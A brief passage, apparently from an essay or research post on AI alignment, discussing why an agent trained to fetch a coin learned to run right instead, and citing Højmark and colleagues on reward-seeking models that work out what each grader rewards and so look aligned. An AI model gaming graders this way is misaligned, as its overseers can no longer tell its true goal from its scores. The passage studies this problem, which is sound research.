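None of these limits would have corrected the coin agent's goal, because its reward was already right, but more varied training could have. If the coin gives a reward of 10 and is out of the way in a tenth of the levels, always running right earns 9 on average, while going for the coin earns 10. Højmark and colleagues point out that more varied training may not correct reward-seeking. A model that correctly works out what each grader rewards will also score well in the new environments, so its rewards don't distinguish it from a model that shares the designer's goal.
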